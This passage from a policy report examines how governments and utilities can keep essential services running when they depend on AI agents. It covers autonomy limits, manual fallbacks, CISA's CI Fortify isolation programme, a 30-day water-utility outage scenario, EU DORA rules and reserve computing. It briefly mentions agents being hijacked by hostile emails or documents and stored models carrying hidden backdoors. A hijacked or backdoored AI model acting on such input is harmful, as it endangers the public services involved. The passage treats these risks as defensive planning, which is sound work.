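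A government that relies on averages can therefore spend too little on fallback. For the fast adopter, cutting d from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 0.32 to capability when the agents are gone. Multiplied by a q of 0.03, this is worth only about 0.01 a year, so a finance ministry might reasonably refuse to pay more. A defence ministry facing a rival with a capability of 0.8 would see it differently. The country's capability is 1.40 with its agents working, but without them the country is weaker than the rival if d is 0.5 and stronger if d is 0.1. The two are equal at d = 0.25. Below that, the rival would be weaker even after a successful attack, so it has less reason to strike first.

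## What resilience would require

In the last example, a country has to keep about three-quarters of its old capacity to stay level with its rival after losing its agents. Most of that work falls to the engineers and managers of each service. Governments matter where a service's staff cannot protect it themselves, for example when every cloud company it could use is subject to the same foreign government.

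### Limiting what an agent can do

Owners can reduce the harm from a hijacked or mistaken agent by restricting its actions in advance. Microsoft's advice for software teams, *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points*, ranks actions by how easy they are to reverse and by their "blast radius", meaning how much else an action affects if it goes wrong.

| Can someone reverse it? | How far would damage spread? | What the agent may do |
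|---|---|---|
| Easily | Not far | Act alone |
| Easily | Some way | Act once a person approves |
| Hardly | Not far | Act once a person approves |
| Hardly | Some way or far | Suggest only; a person acts |

Reversing an action does not always undo the damage it caused. Microsoft gives the example of changing the settings of a live software system, where a mistake may cause damage within seconds. Similarly, an operator can reopen a valve, but closing it too fast may already have burst the pipe.

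A delay can make many actions easier to reverse. Suppose an office's agents pay $160,000 in claims a day, and an intruder redirects the money for five days before anyone notices. The office loses $800,000. If it holds every payment for two days, staff can cancel the last two days' payments and the loss falls to $480,000. Each day of delay saves one day's payments, so a five-day hold would prevent the whole loss, but honest claimants would wait five days longer for their money. The office could hold only unusual payments, though an intruder who learned the rule would make the payments look ordinary.

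The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise owners to increase an agent's autonomy in stages and withdraw that autonomy after failures. They want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval, and they want agents to stop when uncertain and pass the case to a person.

That last rule works only if someone is free to take the case. In the earlier example, an office receives 1,000 cases a day. Agents handle 800 and staff handle the other 200, though they could handle 300. Agents can therefore pass back at most 100 of their cases, or one in eight, before a queue forms. An attacker who couldn't corrupt the agents could still block the office by sending them confusing documents.

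Limits should be tighter for equipment that can injure people. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote, covers the computers that run physical machinery. The agencies think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because the models can make things up. They are less concerned about older kinds of machine learning, such as those that detect a failing pump from its vibrations.

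Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI copes with the ordinary variation in its training data but struggles with a cascading crisis unlike anything it has seen. They propose matching the level of human oversight to the sector. Their claim about crises is an argument rather than a test result, but if it is right, an agent would need the most supervision when its supervisors were busiest.

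### Keeping a second way to run the service

Restrictions do not help when the agents are unavailable. A service also needs a guaranteed minimum level and a time limit for restoring it. A benefits office might promise to make every urgent payment within two days, whatever has failed. A power company might promise a hospital and a naval base a fixed number of megawatts within four hours. Managers can then check whether they have the people and equipment to meet these targets.

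The fallback can include simple automation. Traffic lights can run on fixed timers, and a pump can start whenever its tank falls below a set level. CISA and its partners want operators to decide beforehand how badly an AI system must perform before they go back to a simpler one, and to write down how to bypass the AI. Unlike a second AI model, a simple rule doesn't read text, so nobody can hijack it with a hostile email, although an intruder can still attack the controller that runs it.

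Fallbacks decay when nobody uses them. A valve seizes, a password changes, or the one person who knew the procedure retires. Suppose that something of this kind breaks a manual procedure once every two years on average, and that each test finds the fault and leads to an immediate repair. If λ is the number of faults a year and T is the number of years between tests, the average chance that the procedure does not work when needed is

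1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

| Test | Chance that the fallback fails when needed |
|---|---|
| Every month | 2% |
| Every three months | 6% |
| Every year | 21% |
| Every five years | 63% |

A plan that an auditor checks every five years is more likely to fail than to work. Frequent tests take time, but a short monthly drill may be more useful than a large exercise once a decade.

Staff also need practice, in some skills more than others. In a 2014 study, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually switched off the automation. The pilots still handled the aircraft well, even those who rarely flew by hand, but they did worse at mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. The study was small, and flying differs from running a water plant, but the result suggests that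 drills should make people diagnose problems and decide what to do, skills that are harder to teach than operating the controls. CISA and its partners similarly suggest training operators to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including voltage readings and their own senses.

Important services should use different models if one flaw could stop several of them at once. Leading models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies, so the buyer has to test for overlap. Suppose a utility runs two models on 1,000 of its past cases, and the first fails on 50 and the second on 60. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail on about three cases. If both fail on 25, the second model correctly handles only half of the cases the first one fails. The utility should repeat the test with hostile inputs, because an attacker cares more about failures those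 inputs can cause than about ordinary mistakes.

A second model also gives intruders another system to attack. The utility can limit this risk by withholding the spare model's credentials until it is needed, but someone must then be able to issue them while the usual systems are down.

### CI Fortify

The American programme CI Fortify asks operators of essential services to prepare to run in isolation. CISA launched it in May 2026, following advice Australia published the year before, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. The programme is partly a response to fears that China would use access like Volt Typhoon's in a war over Taiwan. CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their phone and internet links, vendors and other suppliers would be unreliable, and intruders would already have some access to their control systems. Operators should be able to work safely without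 those links and suppliers "for weeks to months". ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* adds cloud platforms to what water plants, pipelines and power companies should be able to do without.

The programme has two goals, isolation and recovery. Isolation means running an essential service while deliberately cut off from outside networks and suppliers. Recovery means restoring or replacing damaged systems, or running the service by hand if isolation fails. A recovery plan can depend on things that have failed. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's note, mentions procedures that rely on licensing servers. A utility could have an intact backup of its control software and be unable to start it, because the software must first contact its maker's licensing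 server.

In July, CISA (2026) published more detailed advice with the FBI and agencies abroad, calling physical separation the best protection and offering temporary measures for operators that cannot achieve it. ASD's ACSC (2026), the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, explains how to separate systems. Operators identify their most important customers, list the smallest set of systems that can serve them, and record every connection between those systems and anything else. They then remove hidden dependencies, such as control computers that use the office network to check passwords or get the time.

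The centre recommends cutting connections in steps as a threat grows. Its example, an imaginary electricity transmission company, does this in order:

1. Stop staff from reaching the control systems from home.
2. Stop remote access from inside the company's own buildings.
3. Cut all links between the control systems and other networks.
4. Cut the less important links with other companies' control systems.
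5. Isolate the most vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each step and keeps a printed copy of the plan. It should test isolating all its vital systems together, because testing one at a time can miss dependencies they share. Isolation is also risky because the isolated computers miss security updates, outside specialists can see less of what happens on them, and staff who carry files across on memory sticks may carry malware too.

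The third cut disconnects an operator from AI agents that run in the cloud. An operator that isolates itself early also loses those agents early, which can make it hesitate. Suppose isolation costs a utility $100,000 a day and an attack would cost it $5 million. The utility should isolate on any day when the chance of an attack is above 2 per cent. If it comes to rely on agents and isolation now costs $400,000 a day, it should wait until the chance is above 8 per cent. Dependence on agents therefore makes isolation a weaker defence, even if disconnecting is physically as easy as before.

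Isolation has worked on a national scale at least once. On 24 February 2022, Ukraine disconnected its power grid from those of Russia and Belarus for a test that it expected to last three days. Russia invaded a few hours later, and the grid ran alone until it joined the European network on 16 March. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania made a similar switch in February 2025 after about a day alone. Both disconnections were planned and cut operators off only from neighbouring grids. The operators still had their vendors, telephones and software suppliers, so nobody has yet publicly tested what CISA is asking for.

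Critics of CI Fortify mostly accept its aim but doubt that operators will pay for it. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told CSO Online (*CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation*, 2026) that the advice calls for a lot of standby equipment and that many companies won't buy it. James Winebrenner, who heads the network security company Elisity, said that most operators cannot list the outside companies they depend on. He has a commercial interest in the claim, since Elisity sells products for this kind of problem, but a utility that has used contractors for decades may well find the list hard to draw up.

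CISA is also short of staff. It plans to assess how well individual operators could run in isolation and has begun with a pilot group. Cybersecurity Dive reports that its regional offices, which will do much of this work, lost many employees to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations. The administration has since let the agency hire 329 people.

### A water utility cut off for 30 days

A hypothetical water utility shows which preparations matter and when. It supplies 300,000 people with 60 million litres of water a day through 40 pumping stations. Its tanks hold 16 hours of average demand when full. AI agents forecast demand, run the pumps at night when electricity is cheap, order chemicals and send out repair crews. One cloud company hosts the agents, the staff's logins, the maintenance records and the billing system. At 6 pm on a Monday, the cloud company's services go down for 30 days.

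To save money, the agents let the tanks fall to 40 per cent by early evening, enough for 6.4 hours of average demand. Demand at that time is about 30 per cent above average, so the tanks will last about five hours.

| Time since the cut | Utility that prepared | Utility that did not |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 minutes | Screens freeze; controllers at each station notice the silence and switch to a simple rule: pump whenever the tank is below 60% | Screens freeze; pumps stay off, waiting for the night schedule |
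| First hour | Staff log in with accounts stored on site | Staff cannot log in; managers phone the field operators |
| Hours 1 to 5 | Operators watch tank levels over the utility's own radio network | Six operators drive out and start pumps by hand, at 45 minutes a station |
| Hour 5 | Tanks are refilling | Crews have reached 32 of the 40 stations; the tanks at the other eight are empty |
| Hours 6 to 24 | Crews visit stations to check the readings | Pressure returns; the utility tells residents to boil water, because dirty groundwater may have entered the pipes |

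At the end of the first day both utilities are supplying water. The unprepared one cannot see its tank levels remotely, so operators visit every station twice a day. This takes 60 hours of work a day, which six operators can cover by each working 10 hours with no days off. They might keep that up for a week. On normal shifts they can cover only about 34 hours a day. The prepared utility has its radio network, so its operators visit each station once a day, which takes 30 hours and fits within normal shifts.

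Chemicals run short towards the end of the first week. The agents had cut the stock of chlorine solution to seven days' supply and ordered more whenever it ran low. Delivery takes five days. If staff at the unprepared utility first notice on day 4 that nobody has ordered more, the delivery arrives on day 9, and the plant goes two days without disinfectant. The prepared utility keeps 14 days' supply and telephones its order on the first morning. It can't store several months' supply because chlorine solution weakens with age, and faster in hot weather.

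By the second week, the unprepared utility needs extra people. It can ask retired operators, contractors and neighbouring utilities, but utilities that used the same cloud company need help too. ASD's ACSC expects that operators will compete for the same vendors, fuel, chemicals and emergency specialists during a crisis.

The utility also cannot easily give a hospital priority. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, pointed out at the launch of CI Fortify that energy and transport companies can choose which customers to serve when capacity falls, but water systems don't work that way. A hospital that uses 300,000 litres a day would need ten deliveries a day from a 30,000-litre tanker. A storage tank on the hospital's roof or grounds would be better, but somebody has to build it beforehand.

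In the third week, missing security updates and the memory sticks that staff use to move files become concerns. If the prepared utility has stored an open-weight model and tested it on its own machine, the model can draft replies to customers and plan repair rounds. It should not control pumps that the simple rule already runs well.

By the fourth week, the utility is short of cash. Its 120,000 accounts each pay $40 a month, so it is missing $4.8 million in payments. Customers still owe this money, but the utility has to pay wages and chemical suppliers before it arrives. Resilience therefore requires a cash reserve or an agreed loan as well as spare equipment such as pumps.

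When the cloud company comes back, both utilities have more work to do. The unprepared utility has 2,400 tank readings on paper, and both utilities' agents have missed a month of data. Staff should first find out why the service stopped and whether anyone changed the agents, then reconnect one system at a time. For a week or two, the agents should only suggest pump schedules, which staff compare with their own.

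Real networks differ from this one, and some tanks fill by gravity. An intruder who also locked staff out of the station controllers, as happened to American water utilities in July, would disable the simple pumping rule. Both utilities would then need people at the pumps. Still, a pumping rule, a few local accounts, an extra week of chlorine and a radio network made most of the difference between them, and all of these are cheap. The prepared utility could have adopted agents just as fast.

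### Maps, stress tests and rules for suppliers

A utility can't tell from its own contracts whether half the country's hospitals rent from the same cloud company, but a government can find out by mapping dependencies. The American energy department already uses AI to model how critical systems depend on each other, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). The map should also record how much urgent work passes through each link. Attackers could use it to choose targets, so the government has to protect it well.

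The European Union has gone furthest in requiring firms to map their dependence on technology suppliers, although only in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, report serious incidents, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. The most important firms must also hire testers to attack their live systems at least once every three years.

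Regulators use the registers to identify suppliers that many firms share. In November 2025 they named the first 19 critical suppliers, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the 19 was mainly an AI developer, but the three cloud companies sell access to leading models, so part of the supply of agents to European banks comes under supervision.

The regulators can inspect a critical supplier and demand documents. If it refuses, they can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. For a company with sales of $100 billion a year, that would be about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million over six months. They have less power to make the supplier follow their recommendations. If it ignores one, the last resort is for national supervisors to make banks suspend or end their use of the service,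 which would cause some of the disruption that the law is meant to prevent. DORA can make European customers better prepared to leave a supplier, but it cannot stop a foreign government from ordering the supplier to cut them off.

Stress tests check whether such plans would work. In 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack that had got past their defences and damaged their main databases, and 28 of them had to carry out an actual recovery test. The ECB found that most had reasonable plans but many needed to improve, for example in estimating their losses and restoring from backups. A similar test for agents could ask a bank or ministry to process a day's work without them. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky wants to test the infrastructure beneath AI in the same way, to find out whether the failure of one component would spread.

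### Computing, models and records in reserve

A ministry that loses its supplier needs a model, chips to run it on, and its own records to restart its agents. The model is the cheapest of the three. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive, and a government could save a newer model every few months. It would also have to store the software that runs the model and test both on real cases for hidden backdoors and ordinary mistakes.

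Chips cost much more. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, calls "continuity of compute" a national security priority in *Securing the Stack* (2026), since an interruption at a data centre could stop vital functions. How many chips a country needs in reserve depends on what it is willing to switch off. Suppose its agents normally use 50,000 chips and a tenth of the work is essential. A reserve of 5,000 chips would fill about 70 racks and draw a little over 8 megawatts. At an assumed $50,000 a chip, including the building and network, it would cost $250 million. Universities could use the reserve in normal times, on condition that the government takes it over in an emergency. They would also notice when chips break.

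A reserve at home protects against a supplier cutting off service but not against missiles or a blackout, and 70 racks in one room make a single target. A reserve in an allied country is less exposed to attacks and blackouts at home, but like a foreign cloud service, it can be cut off by a decision made abroad. A country close to an enemy probably wants some of each. Allies could save money by sharing a reserve, provided they don't all expect to need it in the same war.

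The best-known model for protecting records is Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg. Estonia owns the servers and controls the data, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. A data embassy solves the legal problem faced by some customers in the Gulf, whose national laws kept the only copies of their data inside the country. It does not by itself provide the AI chips needed to run agents, so a ministry could have safe records in Luxembourg but no agents to work on them.

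Governments also need to practise working without AI. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching its students to navigate by the stars in 2015, after dropping the subject almost a decade earlier, partly out of concern about attacks on satellite navigation. Civilian offices could run similar drills, but these would create backlogs. If the office with 1,000 cases a day turned off its agents for one day, 700 cases would wait, and the office would need a week to clear them. It could avoid most of this backlog by having one team at a time work without agents, although such a drill would not reveal weaknesses the teams share.

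### Whether to call AI critical infrastructure

American officials and advocacy groups disagree on how much of this the federal government should organise. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls on the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. CISA has proposed four tests for a new sector: its parts provide a common function, its disruption would cause debilitating harm, existing rules fail to manage its risks, and it would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation.

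ARI thinks AI meets all four, because many other sectors build on models from a few companies and because AI and sectors such as energy increasingly depend on each other. A designation would give AI a lead agency and give companies a way to share warnings. It would also help the government decide which companies belong to the sector and develop security standards for them. ARI also wants Congress to let the government set minimum security requirements.

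The third test is the most doubtful because data centres, cloud companies and power stations already belong to recognised sectors, which a new one would overlap. ARI tries to solve this by counting outside infrastructure as part of the AI sector only when it is built for AI or becomes an inherent part of running AI. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) explains that choosing the lead agency would also be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. ARI prefers CISA, which has just lost many of its staff.

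A critical infrastructure designation would probably change less than either side expects. The United States gave election systems that designation in January 2017, which brought states help and information but no new federal requirements. Most of what ARI wants depends on Congress passing and funding laws.

In their December 2026 agenda for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues treat resilience as a question of timing. Drawing on a year of research on AI and critical infrastructure, they want federal and state governments and businesses to apply to AI the practices that already make other new technologies safer in critical systems. A failed model at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water. They expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in when a system fails.

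They argue for acting now because reversing course is becoming more costly and because they think the boom in AI investment is strong enough to pay for resilience. This is convincing for fallback capacity, since a utility can keep six experienced operators far more easily than it can recruit and train six new ones five years from now. It is less convincing for detailed rules about how models must work, because models change within months and an early rule may fit the wrong kind of system.

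Other groups are working on recommendations too. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry group's paper based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations on basic security, using AI to defend industrial systems, and keeping services running during disruption. Basic security would have helped most against the crude attacks on water utilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026) announces that the think tank will present results on 9 December from a 100-day project on life-safety services.

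### Evidence, cost and who pays

Some of these measures have worked in real emergencies, while others exist only on paper.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation by practised staff | Loss of agents or control software | Strong for small numbers of actions, as in Ukraine; weak for millions of transactions |
| Copies of data in another country | Destruction of a data centre | Strong; companies with copies recovered quickly after the strikes in the Gulf |
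| Isolation | Intruders, or loss of outside suppliers | Real cases of separated power grids, but none of months without vendors |
| Narrow permissions and reversible actions | Hijacked or mistaken agents | Long experience with ordinary software; little measurement with agents |
| Several different models | A flaw in one model | Mixed; laboratory studies find that models overlap |
| Rules for critical suppliers | Failure of a shared supplier | In force for European finance, but too new to judge |
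| Stored models and reserve computing | Withdrawal by a supplier | Mostly proposals |

The measures with the best evidence are also the most ordinary, and they cost money every year. Suppose agents save the water utility $3 million a year. To stay prepared, it spends $450,000 on five extra operators, $200,000 on maintaining its radio network and local servers, and $150,000 on drills and chemical stocks. These measures cost $800,000 in total, more than a quarter of the saving. Agents are still worth having, since the utility keeps $2.2 million a year, but a manager who promised the full $3 million would have to explain the shortfall.

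Suppose a 30-day cut costs the whole city $40 million if the utility is unprepared and $5 million if it is prepared. Preparation then saves $35 million each time, so spending the $800,000 is worthwhile if the chance of such a cut is above 2.3 per cent a year. But households, restaurants and hospitals bear most of the harm. If the utility itself would save only $7 million, the spending is worthwhile for the utility only when the chance is above 11.4 per cent. For any risk between those two figures, the fallback is worthwhile for the city, but the utility has no financial reason to provide it.

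Voluntary guidance such as CI Fortify does little to close that gap. A government could require a minimum service level and test it, pay part of the cost, or make utilities liable for more of the harm. A requirement is the easiest to check, although requiring only a written plan would do little to ensure that utilities could maintain service. Liability works badly for a utility that could go bankrupt before it had paid everyone. Public money makes the most sense for small water systems, which have too few customers to spread the cost of extra operators. Five extra operators costing a total of $450,000 a year would add $1.50 to each person's annual bill in a system serving 300,000 people, but $150 in a town of 3,000.
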